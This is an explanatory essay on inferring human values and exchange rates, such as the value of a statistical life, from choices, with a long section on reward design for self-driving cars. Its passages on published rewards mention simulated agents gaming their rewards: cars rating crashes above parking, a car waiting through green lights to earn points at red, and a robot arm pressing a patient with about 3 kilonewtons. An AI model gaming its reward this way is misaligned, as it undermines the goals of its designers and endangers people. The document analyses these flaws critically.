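# Learning Human Values and Moral Trade-offs from Examples of Human Judgement

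## What a moral trade-off is and what counts as evidence of one

A moral trade-off is a choice to give up some of one good to get more of another, where the goods include people's lives, health or other serious interests. A driver accepts a slightly higher chance of a fatal crash to arrive sooner. A transplant committee gives a kidney to one patient when another also needs it. People make such choices constantly, usually without stating a rule. A machine that drives a car or ranks patients needs some kind of rule, and researchers in economics, decision analysis and machine learning have developed several ways to derive one from human judgement.

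Driving is a convenient case because time and risk are measurable and drivers seem to weigh them. *Trade-Off Decisions in Selecting Driving Speeds*, an appendix to *Managing Speed*, points out that virtually nobody drives as fast as the car can go, even on roads with little or no enforcement. Fear of a fine can't explain this, or why drivers often slow to well below the limit in bad weather.

### The basic terms

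An *attribute* is a measurable feature of an outcome that matters to someone. For a car journey, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress to the destination, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on the world outside the car. An *exchange rate* is how much of one attribute a person would give up for one unit of another, for example how many extra minutes on the road a driver would accept to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death. The rate need not be constant. According to the speed appendix, a traveller would accept an extra hour for a smaller gain in safety on a very long trip than on a very short one.

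A *utility function* gives each whole outcome one number, higher for better outcomes. The simplest kind multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds up the results. With only two attributes, a driver's utility for a trip might be

U = −(hours of travel) − V × (deaths)

where V is the number of hours the driver would trade for one life. V is an exchange rate, and most of the methods for learning a trade-off come down to estimating numbers like it. The adding-up is itself an assumption. Knox and colleagues note that it could be wrong, for instance if a trip counts as a success only when the car both arrives and avoids a collision.

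Machines that act step by step usually use a *reward function*, which scores each step. A car might lose one sixtieth of a point for every minute on the road and V points at the moment of a fatal crash. The utility G of a trip τ, as described above, is the sum of these scores, or rewards: G(τ) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). Each reward R depends on the situation sₜ, the action aₜ and the situation that follows, sₜ₊₁.

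A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, such as "110 km/h on a dry motorway, 80 in heavy rain". Under a given reward function, one policy is better than another if the trips it produces have higher average utility.

The last term is the *indifference point*, the probability or quantity at which a person judges two options equally good. Knox and colleagues use it to expose the attitude to risk inside a driving objective. They compare a car that stays parked with a car that sets out and either arrives, with probability p, or crashes. The two are equally good when

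G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes).

Suppose an objective scores staying parked at 0, arriving at 1 and crashing at −9,999. The break-even probability of arriving, p, is then 0.9999, so the objective rates driving above staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in 10,000. An engineer who finds that crash rate unacceptable can tell, before any car has moved, that the crash penalty is too small.

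### One choice of speed, worked through

The risks in this example are invented. A 100 km trip takes 60 minutes at 100 km/h and 54.5 minutes at 110 km/h. Suppose the faster speed adds a one in ten million risk that the driver dies, and that nothing else differs between the two trips.

The faster trip saves 5.45 minutes, or 0.0909 hours. To the driver, its added risk is equivalent to losing V × 0.0000001 hours. The saving is larger than this loss if V is below 0.0909 ÷ 0.0000001, or about 909,000 hours. A driver who knowingly chooses 110 therefore values their own life at no more than about 909,000 hours of travel time.

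This is only an upper bound on V, since someone with a V of 600,000 and someone with a V of 5,000 would both pick 110. A lower bound has to come from an offer that the driver turns down. At 120 km/h the trip takes 50 minutes, which saves another 4.55 minutes, or 0.0758 hours. Suppose going from 110 to 120 adds another two in ten million to the risk. A driver who knowingly stops at 110 has declined to take that extra risk to save 0.0758 hours, so V is at least 379,000. More choices, with other times and risks, would narrow the range.

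We can check these magnitudes against the time a driver has left to live. 909,000 hours is about 104 years, counting day and night, which is longer than any driver has left. A driver with forty years to live has about 351,000 hours. If that driver goes no faster than 110, and time in the car counts as lost, V is between 1.1 and 2.6 times the number of hours they have left.

The *value of a statistical life* converts the same numbers into money. It is the total people would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. Knox and colleagues report that the US Department of Transportation put it at $11.6 million in 2020. Dividing that by 909,000 hours gives roughly $12.80 an hour. Someone who values life at the official figure would gain from the step up to 110 if an hour of their time is worth more than this. Economists have made such estimates from actual speeds, with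 much messier data.

The word "knowingly" matters a great deal, because some motorists report that they aren't conscious of any such trade-off. According to the speed appendix, they may rely on rules of thumb, often keyed to the posted limit, that already reflect the trade-off through past experience. This is plausible for rain or a bend the driver knows, but much less plausible for a risk of one in ten million per trip. A person who made the trip every day would have to drive for about 27,000 years before the faster speed could be expected to cause one death. No one learns a risk that small from experience, so the driver's belief about it may be far from the truth, and the inferred V will be wrong by the same factor.

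The observer also has to know what the driver could have chosen. The appendix describes the available options as a *Pareto frontier*, the set of combinations of time and risk that no other available combination improves on in one respect without being worse in the other. A safer car or a better road shifts the frontier without changing the driver's preferences, so someone who speeds up after buying a safer car may have the same V as before.

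### Four sources for a machine's trade-off

An engineer can write the objective by hand, including V. Anyone can then read the number and dispute it. But any attribute the engineer forgets gets a weight of zero, and handwritten driving objectives have had worse flaws than that.

A machine can also learn from observed behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from the behaviour of someone assumed to pursue it. Arora and Doshi (2021) give the example of learning a typical driver's preferences about safety and speed from recordings of cars merging onto a freeway. The people in such recordings bear real risks, which counts in favour of the data, but their driving reflects habit, error and the fear of fines as well as what they want.

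A third possibility is to describe cases and ask people to choose. In a *pairwise comparison*, they choose the better of two options, such as a 60-minute trip at one risk and a 50-minute trip at another. The investigator can vary time and risk separately and ask about events that rarely occur on a road. But respondents risk nothing by their answers, and some may have no answer to give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a person who can't say whether the death of two particular acquaintances would be worse than the death of one particular friend. Further thought may not help. A *forced choice*, which doesn't allow "I cannot decide", will record a preference for that person anyway.

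Finally, people can write verdicts on cases or comment on what a machine has done, for example "you shouldn't have overtaken there, the cyclist had no room". Written judgements can bring in considerations that nobody had listed as attributes, but the exchange rate is only implicit in the wording and may differ between writers.

In practice the sources overlap. Knox and colleagues observe that methods for learning a reward have traditionally assumed a weighted sum of attributes that a person picked beforehand, so part of the learned objective is still specified by hand. They also see no apparent way to check the learned reward without already having the right utility function, and nobody has one for driving.

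### Where the methods come from

The idea of reading preferences from behaviour goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preference through choice, without reference to states of mind. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another was affordable, the purchase reveals a preference for the first. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) traces the work that followed. The most useful result here is Sydney Afriat's, from 1967. He asked when some utility function could account for every purchase in a finite list. The answer is when the choices are consistent, meaning that if they rank basket A at least as high as basket B, directly or through a chain of other choices, the shopper never buys B when A is strictly cheaper.

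Afriat's condition guarantees that some function fits the purchases, but it doesn't show which function is the shopper's own, just as the choice of 110 km/h left a wide range of possible values for V. Economists also didn't generally accept Samuelson's definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of them still treat a preference as something mental and a choice as evidence of it.

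Decision analysts studied trade-offs more directly, by asking people about them. Keeney and Raiffa (1976), in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, set out how a confused decision maker can systematically probe his own feelings to arrive at trade-offs between goals that share no common unit. Their *multiattribute utility* theory gives a formal treatment of the weighted sum over attributes. It was meant for practical use, and Raiffa and Keeney (1975) circulated the manuscript early at an applied research institute in Austria, partly so that project teams there could start using it. The person questioned was also the person making the decision, and would presumably notice if the resulting weights looked wrong. That safeguard is lost when a machine later applies the weights to other people.

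Ng and Russell (2000) brought the problem into machine learning. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents three algorithms for recovering a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal. Two apply when the whole policy is known, and the third applies to the more realistic case where only a limited number of recorded examples are available. Recovering the reward function is useful partly because it carries over to new conditions better than a copied policy does. For example, a car that only copies its owner's speeds has no basis for choosing a speed when the road changes.

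They also met a new form of Afriat's problem, because many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero at every step, for example, makes every policy equally good, so any behaviour is trivially optimal. They therefore preferred reward functions under which the observed policy does better than the alternatives by a wide margin. This yields an answer, but the margin rule is a convention, and nothing in the driver's behaviour supports it over another convention. The problem is worse when the driver may also be making mistakes.

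### Prediction, value and action

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the machine can predict a person's judgement, whether it has found the value behind that judgement, and whether it should act on that value.

Suppose a machine has watched a driver for a year and can predict her speed almost perfectly. She keeps to 100 km/h on the motorway, where driving faster would use more fuel and be more dangerous. She may be trying to save money or to stay safe, and either motive would explain her speed as long as driving faster also costs her more. Then she gets an electric car and free charging at work. She will now speed up if she was saving money, but not if she was avoiding danger. The accuracy of the machine's earlier predictions doesn't show which she will do.

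*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models learn a user's moral values or the superficial features that coincide with them. Each model saw 5, 20 or 40 choices in which the user's preferred value always appeared with the same superficial feature. For example, the user might always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The test question then swapped the pairing, and the model had to predict whether the user would follow the value or the style. Nine widely used models chose the value only 30% of the time on average, below the 50% expected by chance. Explicit instructions to follow the deeper value raised the figure somewhat, but not to 50%.

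The examples fitted both readings equally well, so a model that guessed "style" had not misread the data. The experiment measures which reading models favour when the data don't settle the question. The 30% figure comes from 2025 models and may well have changed since, but the examples are ambiguous whichever model is tested.

Some researchers are more hopeful. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of how people weigh their own interests against those of others, concludes that the values behind a choice "can be recovered from the choice itself", with well-calibrated uncertainty. This only partly contradicts the less hopeful view, because recovery requires a model of how values produce choices, and choices varied enough to separate one value from another. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement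 Learning*, met the second requirement in a simulation of route choice on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. Their method learns both what each value means on a given road and how much weight an agent gives it. Correlations among the values made the weights harder to learn.

A more basic complaint is that a choice shows the conclusion of someone's moral reasoning but not the reasoning itself. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes this complaint and adds that even designing the questions requires a theory of value. For example, one might test a person's integrity by asking about telling the truth when it would be unkind, but only someone who already understands integrity would think to ask that.

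Learning what people value does not settle whether to act on it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises developers who train language models on people's preferences between answers and treat the result as human values. It identifies three assumptions behind this: that preferences represent values adequately, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that fitting a model to preference data is a sound way to make it safe. Someone could reject the third assumption and still think the data accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few philosophers think satisfying a preference is always good, even for the person who has it.

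The V in the worked example came from a driver's decision about her own risk of death, but driving faster also endangers pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars. *Trade-Off Decisions in Selecting Driving Speeds* gives this as the main reason for regulating speed. A self-driving car that had learned its owner's exchange rate exactly, and acted on it, would impose the same risk on those people.

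## Writing a driving objective by hand

An engineer who writes a driving objective has to choose the attributes, give each one a weight and decide how they combine. Knox and colleagues examined how researchers had done this in 19 publications on *reinforcement learning* for driving, in which a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. They studied ten of the reward functions closely and had to ask the designers of nine for details, because only one paper fully described its reward, its time step, the events that end a trip and the rate at which later rewards count for less.

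### Paying for good habits

In at least 13 of the 19 publications, the objective scored driving habits as well as outcomes. Cars gained points for overtaking or keeping their distance. They lost points for straying from the middle of the lane, changing lanes, turning the wheel or, in one case, having the turn signal on. Researchers use this technique, called *reward shaping*, because a car that begins with random actions almost never reaches its destination, so it would learn very little from a reward only for arriving.

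Habits such as staying in lane are usually sensible, but a penalty for changing lanes also applies when the car should move away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Jaritz and colleagues, who wrote one of the ten rewards for a racing game in 2018, noticed that their cars missed the best line partly because the reward held them to the centre of the track. A weight on fuel also makes a car give up other things, but with the right weight the trade can be a good one, because saving fuel has value while staying centred has none in itself.

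Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how a designer can give hints safely. The designer assigns every situation a potential Φ, such as the distance covered so far, and rewards the car only for changes in Φ. If later rewards count in full, each hint is worth Φ(next situation) − Φ(present situation), and the hints over a trip add up to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. As long as every way of ending a trip has the same potential, all trips from a given start receive the same total from hints, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. A car that has earned 500 points for its first 500 metres must then lose all 500 when it crashes. It also loses its points on arrival, so arriving needs its own reward. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, but none of them offered such a guarantee or kept the hints separate from the real objective.

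### A crash compared with a parked car

If a crashed car keeps its points for progress, a reward can rank crashing above staying parked. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway through its trip with one that never leaves its parking space. Presumably all stakeholders would prefer the parked car. The researchers could estimate both scores for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. One of the seven was for the racing game, where ordinary road safety isn't the goal.

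The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave one point per metre of progress and took off 0.00002 points for total collision damage. By one estimate, on a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway scores about 501 and one that stays parked scores 0. CIRL, a driving system from 2018, subtracted 100 points for hitting a pedestrian but added the car's speed in km/h to its score ten times a second, so a car travelling at 60 km/h gained 100 points in about a sixth of a second.

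Penalties for lost time can cause similar problems. A 2019 reward function by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka subtracted one point per second and ten points for a collision, which also ended the trip. A car behind an obstacle that never moves would therefore score higher by hitting it than by waiting more than ten seconds.

### Kilometres per collision

The two rewards that ranked the parked car higher might still tolerate far too many crashes. To find out how many, Knox and colleagues used the indifference point p, the break-even probability of arriving. Rearranging G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes) gives

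p / (1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crashes)] / [G(arrives) − G(parked)]

The left side is the number of successful trips per crash at break-even. The right side is what the car loses by crashing divided by what it gains by arriving, both measured from the parked car's score. The crashed trip covers half the route, so

km per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

With invented scores of 0 for staying parked, 10 for arriving and −100 for crashing, and trips of 10 km, p = 100/110, or about 0.909. That means ten successful trips per crash, or (10 + 0.5) × 10 = 105 km per collision. A designer who wants at least a million kilometres between collisions needs 99,999.5 successful trips per crash, which requires a crash score of −999,995, about ten thousand times the original penalty. Few people would arrive at that score by picking a number that felt severe.

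The two published rewards rated driving and parking equally at 0.11 km and 1.02 km per collision. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 cover roughly 2,000 km per collision, by multiplying the crash rate for drivers of that age by 37. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. Even the strictest would rate driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers. The human figures include only crashes reported to the police, so the real gap is smaller, but surely not 2,000 times smaller.

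### The car that won't move

Designers keep crash penalties low because a car crashes constantly at the start of training. If a crash scored −1,000,000, any attempt to drive would score worse than staying parked, so the program would correctly learn to stay parked and never get the practice it needs.

Knox and colleagues reply that this confuses the objective with the training method. The size of penalty the car can learn from depends on how well it currently drives, but the severity of a crash does not. An engineer could start from a policy that already drives tolerably, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value during training. This seems right in principle, but they did not test it and left a demonstration to future work.

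A large collision penalty can discourage a car from driving at all. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) kept its extra collision penalty small so that, early in training, the car would not be penalized for starting to drive. Rewards can also encourage idling without a large penalty. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists, among the terms in use, a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a parked car can collect for the whole trip.

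### What the score omits or counts twice

Even with the right crash penalty, a car may accelerate and brake violently if its score doesn't account for passenger comfort. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found that many designs left out comfort and that the designs they reviewed consistently overlooked economic factors such as fuel.

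An objective can also count the same attribute twice. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, both count damage to the car. Deleting either term would leave a gap, because the collision term also covers injuries and the repair term also covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision term into harm to people, harm to other objects and damage to the car, then removing the last part.

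Progress is harder to measure than it looks. The obvious measure is the fraction of the route completed, which adds up to 1 over a successful trip. But it gives the same average, 0.5, to a car that always stops halfway and a car that completes half its trips and declines the rest before setting off. Most commuters would much rather have a ride cancelled than be left halfway to work. A better measure would depend on what the passenger can do where the car stops. Someone going to a pharmacy for urgent medicine loses more from an incomplete trip than someone going for a snack, and the car usually can't tell which passenger it has.

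### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight wrote a weighted sum of attributes, trained a car on it, and then adjusted the weights or attributes until the car drove acceptably.

Tuning like this fits the reward to one learning algorithm, one amount of training and one set of roads, and the reward's effect elsewhere is unknown. A later comparison of algorithms on the same reward will also tend to favour the one the designer used for tuning. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for hints that the designer keeps separate from the objective, and when watching the car shows the designer that they had misunderstood what they wanted.

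*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) still sets its values by hand, at 2 for respecting traffic rules, 10 for unsafe behaviour and 50 for severe violations, "after empirical fine-tuning". Language models can now do the tuning too, by writing a reward as code, training a policy on it and revising it based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on simulated robots and finds diminishing returns from further rounds of revision, probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums and the later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients.

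Even after all this tuning, a policy can score well and behave badly. Of 67 policies learned for a simulated humanoid, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. A robot arm that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kg. The raters were two of the researchers, but other raters would probably agree that the robot arm behaved badly.

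*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses a tuned reward more cautiously, as evidence about what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind when writing it. The machine infers which objectives could have led to that reward, and avoids risks in situations the designer had not considered. A car whose reward was tuned for dry roads would therefore have reason to be cautious on ice.

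### Pricing everything in money

Trial and error is tempting partly because the attributes have different units. Breaking a traffic law, for example, can lead to a fine, time in court or time in prison. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every attribute in a currency, so that they can be added without further weights. The objective would be the expected change in net profit caused by a trip, summed over everyone it affects. Where an outcome has no market price, the designer would estimate what people would pay for it, as governments do for small reductions in the risk of death.

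*Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2024) tried a narrower version that counts a truck's operating costs. In its simulation, a 2.2 km motorway trip brings in €2.78 and costs about €2.30 in energy and driver's time, while a crash costs €1,000. If declining the trip costs nothing, the indifference test works on these prices as it does on points. The truck gains about €0.48 by arriving and loses about €1,001 by crashing halfway, so it breaks even at roughly 2,086 successful trips per crash, or one crash every 4,600 km.

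This is more than twice the distance for the drunk teenagers and far better than the earlier rewards achieved, but well short of the roughly 75,000 km that the same estimates imply for 16 and 17 year olds in general. The result also depends on the profit. If the trip earned €0.96 instead of €0.48, the truck would break even at about twice the crash rate.

The crash price matters most. The follow-up paper, *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026), sets it to the share of the damage that the truck's owner pays under the insurance policy. This excludes harm to anyone else, which the insurer and the victims bear. At the 2024 profit, the crash price would have to be about €218,000 to meet a requirement of one million kilometres per collision. If we treat euros and dollars as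 equal, the official US value of a statistical life would justify that price if about one crash in fifty killed someone.

Some of the other prices are harder to find. A passenger may be frightened when the car brakes later than they would have, even if the car was fully in control. Surveys could measure this, but Knox and colleagues worry about biased answers and about questioning people after every ride. Willingness to pay also rises with income, so adding it up across everyone affected would give more weight to the comfort of rich passengers unless the designer corrected for it.

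Pricing did not remove the need for tuning either. The follow-up reports that in the 2024 work the truck learned stable behaviour from simpler, safety-focused rewards but struggled with several objectives at once, which required careful manual weighting. Once a designer multiplies the euro amounts by weights, the total is no longer in euros and the designer is again setting the exchange rates by trial and error. The 2026 design keeps safety, energy and driver's time as three separate sums and trains one policy that accepts any set of weights, so the operator can choose the weights after training. Knox and colleagues point out that most of their checks also apply to that later choice.

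### Reward designs of 2025 and 2026

Several recent designs make the car respond to danger before a crash happens. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) respond directly to the criticisms by Knox and colleagues. They penalise coming too close to another vehicle, with a margin based partly on stopping distances. They also penalise faster crashes more heavily and drop the penalty for running out of time. At simulated junctions without traffic lights, the collision rate in the lightest traffic fell from 42.5% of trips, under a reward for progress and traffic rules alone, to 19.6%. In the densest traffic it fell from 61.9% to 38.8%.

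Under this reward, a car gains up to 50 points for arriving and loses 25 to 50 for crashing. If only these final scores count, a parked car gets 0, which now correctly ranks it above a car that crashes. The tolerance for risk is still very high, since a car that crashed at full speed on two trips in five would outscore one that stayed parked.

Other recent rewards give similar results. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) penalises hitting a pedestrian or cyclist more than hitting a vehicle. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses *self-play*, in which simulated cars learn by driving among one another. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) adds a tenth of the car's speed to a crash penalty that varies at random between 0 and 3, and separately penalises being on course for an imminent collision.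 The table again counts only the scores for arriving and crashing.

| Reward | Arriving | Crashing | Break-even (trip lengths per collision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abouelazm and colleagues | 50 | −25 to −50 | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, pedestrian or cyclist | 25 | −15 | 1.1 |
| *Building reliable sim driving agents* | 1 | −0.75 | 1.25 |
| *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, at a speed of 10 | 1 | −1 to −4 | 1.5 to 4.5 |

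Even if every simulated trip were 10 km long, the drunk teenagers' 2,000 km would equal 200 trip lengths, and simulated trips are usually much shorter. The comparison is somewhat unfair to these designs, because work on safe reinforcement learning often limits risk through a separate constraint, in which case the reward alone understates the car's caution, and because cars that exist only in a simulator can't hurt anyone. But an engineer who copied one of these rewards into a real vehicle would also copy its exchange rate.

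Jaeger and colleagues went back to a very simple reward. Completing the route earns 100 points, and a collision ends the trip and subtracts one point. Lesser faults, such as speeding, reduce the points earned while they last. A car that crashes halfway therefore scores 49, while a parked car scores 0, so the design fails the simplest of the checks. It also rewards the fraction of the route completed, which has the weakness described above.

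They defend it by arguing that only a complete trip without faults earns the full score, so the best possible policy is the right one. This holds as long as a faultless trip is possible. On a real road some risk always remains, and the penalty for a crash determines how much risk the car should accept. Under this reward, a car that crashes loses the points for the rest of the route plus one more, so a car that has covered 90% of its route has only 11 points to lose.

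In simulation, a car trained with the simple reward nevertheless drove much better than Roach, an older system with a heavily shaped reward. On a benchmark that combines route completion with penalties for faults, the car scored 64 and Roach scored 22. Roach's reward gave points for standing still at red lights, and in some training runs with that reward, the car learned to wait through the green light to get more points at the next red. Much of the improvement came from training on far more data, which the simple reward made possible.

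Shaping is still common. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) rewards speed and penalises distance from the lane centre. Language models also use shaping when they write rewards. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), they wrote 200 rewards for a racing game, and staying near the centre line was among the ten most common components. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. A stretch gets −5 if the car collides or strays more than half a metre outside the drivable area. Any other stretch earns points for progress, reduced by factors for safety and comfort. If these scores were added up over a trip, a car that had earned more than 5 points before it crashed would still score higher than a parked car.

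Some self-play projects vary the weights during training. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, draw most of the weights at random and give them to the policy as inputs, to fill the road with different kinds of driver. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also varies the weights from car to car, and halts any car that causes a collision. It then fixes one set of weights for the finished policy. Training across many weights gives designers a choice of drivers, but no evidence about which crash penalty is right.

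## Reading a trade-off from how people drive

An engineer can try to infer a crash penalty from the speeds people choose rather than guess it. The appendix *Trade-Off Decisions in Selecting Driving Speeds* explains this using a graph with travel time on the horizontal axis and risk on the vertical axis. The frontier slopes downwards because a driver on it can save time only by taking more risk. Each line of constant utility joins combinations of time and risk that the driver finds equally good. The driver does best where the frontier just touches the most desirable line within reach. Someone who values their life highly would give up a lot of time for a small cut in risk, so their lines are fairly flat and their best point is at the slow, safe end.

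At that point the frontier and the line have the same slope. The slope of the frontier depends on cars and roads, so an observer can measure it, and it equals the driver's exchange rate. Let t(s) be the hours a trip takes at speed s, and r(s) the risk of death. A driver with the simple utility function from the first section wants t(s) + V × r(s) to be as small as possible. At the best speed, the time gained by going slightly faster exactly offsets the added risk, so

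V = (hours saved per extra km/h) ÷ (risk added per extra km/h)

In the invented 100 km trip, driving one km/h faster at 110 km/h saves about 0.00826 hours, or 30 seconds, and adds a risk of death of roughly 1.5 in 100 million. Dividing the time saved by the added risk gives a V of about 551,000 hours. The choice among three fixed speeds only placed V between 379,000 and 909,000 hours. A driver who can pick any speed reveals a single value of V, provided that the observer knows both the time saved and the added risk.

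The added risk is much harder to measure than the time. Nearly all trips end safely, so nobody can observe the risk in one driver's record. Economists have looked at whole states instead.

### Hours saved per life lost

In 1974 the US Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 mph to save fuel. In 1987 it let states raise the limit to 65 mph on rural interstate highways, and forty states did almost immediately. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life*, treated each state's decision as a choice between two speeds. The higher limit increased speeds by about 4%, or 2.5 mph, and fatality rates by roughly 35%. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death.

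*Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), a shorter paper by the same two economists, reports that vehicles spent 6.122 billion hours on rural interstates in the adopting states they studied from 1982 to 1986, and that 5,187 people died there. Driving 4% faster cuts travel time by about 3.8%, or 235 million hours. A 35% rise in deaths is about 1,815 more people killed, so drivers saved roughly 130,000 hours per additional death. The economists' own estimate is about 125,000 hours, based on a regression in which 10% more deaths went with 1 to 1.1% less travel time. The average wage in those states was $12.33 an hour in 1997 dollars, so the time saved per additional death was worth $1.54 million.

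Like the choice of 110 km/h, this gives only an upper bound, because a state that valued a life less would also have accepted the offer. The seven eligible states that kept the 55 mph limit could in principle supply a lower bound. Ashenfelter and Greenstone modelled which states adopted the higher limit, but their estimates of the value of a life were imprecise.

The inference assumes that lawmakers knew what they were trading and acted for a voter near the middle of the range. In support, the two economists cite a widely distributed 1984 National Research Council report on the effects of speed limits, and note that no state later reversed its decision. The size of the trade gives some reason for doubt. The states saved 125,000 vehicle-hours for each death, which is about 14 years, counting day and night, while a person killed with forty years left to live loses about 351,000 hours. The states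 therefore gave up nearly three hours of life for each vehicle-hour saved, and even with two people in every car, the time lost would exceed the time saved. Voters may have wanted that trade, since each of them bore only a tiny share of the risk, but the same outcome would also be expected if few of them had done the calculation.

Ashenfelter and Greenstone used only the differences in speed that the change in the law had produced. Across roads and years, speeds and deaths are almost unrelated, because people slow down where the road is dangerous. An estimate based on all the differences in speed would have been badly wrong, putting the value of time saved per death somewhere between minus $10,000 and $40,000. A machine that learns from recordings of ordinary driving usually has no such change in the law to use.

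The $1.54 million estimate also has a sampling error of about a third of its size. Separate estimates for the 21 states with usable data ranged from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, a spread that chance alone could explain. The weighted average of all 21 was $1.14 million, but the three statistically significant estimates averaged $2.31 million. If journals had published only those three, the published average would have been about twice as high. Ashenfelter and Greenstone suspect that the same selection inflates other estimates of the value of life.

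The official figure is now much higher than their bound. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and real incomes, gives $14.2 million for 2025. Consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so the upper bound is about $3.1 million in today's money. An hour on the road would have to be worth about $114 for 125,000 hours to be worth $14.2 million. An engineer who based a car's crash penalty on the states' behaviour would therefore make the car accept several times as much risk to save the same time as an engineer who used the department's figure.

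The count of deaths is also open to dispute. Lave and Elias, two economists at the University of California, Irvine, criticised earlier evaluations of the 65 mph limit for measuring only its local effects. Many highway patrol chiefs had wanted to move officers from speed enforcement on the interstates to other roads and other safety work, and the new limit allowed them to. If that saved lives elsewhere, the states saved more hours per life lost than the interstate deaths suggest, and the true upper bound is higher.

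### What an hour is worth

Ashenfelter and Greenstone valued an hour of travel at the full average wage. In *Value of time*, Wolff (2014) estimated the value of an hour from how drivers respond to the price of petrol. Above about 60 mph, a car burns more fuel the faster it goes, so a driver who speeds up saves time but spends more on fuel. At the driver's preferred speed, the value of the time saved by going slightly faster equals the cost of the extra fuel plus any other cost of speed, such as crashes and fines.

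Wolff used hourly speeds from eight rural motorway sites in Washington State between 2005 and 2008, keeping only dry, clear hours above freezing with free-flowing traffic. In the late afternoon, when speeds were highest, a $1 per gallon rise in the fuel price slowed traffic by 0.27 mph. If a driver covering 70.82 miles slows from 70.82 to 70.55 mph when the price goes from $3 to $4, she arrives about 14 seconds later and saves 4.6 cents of fuel. Cars at that time of day carried 1.2 people on average, so the occupants together lose about 16.5 seconds. Saving 4.6 cents for 16.5 seconds of their time works out to $10.02 an hour.

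The slower trip also reduces the expected cost of crashes by 0.6 cents per hour of driving and that of speeding tickets by 0.5 cents. Counting both raises the value of time to $12.70 an hour. Values of $10.02 to $12.70 were 45 to 63% of the average wage. If time were valued at those percentages of the wage, the upper bound from the speed limits would fall from $1.54 million to between $0.7 and $1.0 million.

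A change of 0.27 mph is so small that Wolff doubts many drivers calculated it. He thinks they pay more attention to fuel when it is expensive and slow down slightly. The result also depends on adjusting carefully for the season. A simpler analysis of weekly averages suggested that drivers sped up by 0.46 mph for each extra dollar, because petrol prices and speeds are both higher in summer.

Each study had to assume a value for what the other estimated. Wolff had to assume a value of a statistical life to price the crashes, and Ashenfelter and Greenstone had to assume a value of time to estimate the value of a life. A choice of speed gives only one equation containing the value of time, the value of life, the price of fuel and the expected fine, so an investigator can solve for one of these only after fixing the rest.

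A model of traffic on four-lane rural and suburban roads in Indiana tries to estimate together the costs that drivers attach to lost time, perceived crash risk and the perceived risk of a ticket. It assumes that drivers prefer the speed with the lowest total cost. The model treats the drivers as one population, so differences in speed between roads show what makes drivers feel at risk. The roads differed in the density of junctions, the amount of building alongside and the presence of pavements. Such a model can describe drivers who misjudge the danger, but a value of life calculated from their perceptions would contain the same error. The posted limit also seemed to make fast drivers slow down and slow drivers speed up, and fear of a ticket can't explain why slow drivers would speed up.

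### Matching a driver's totals

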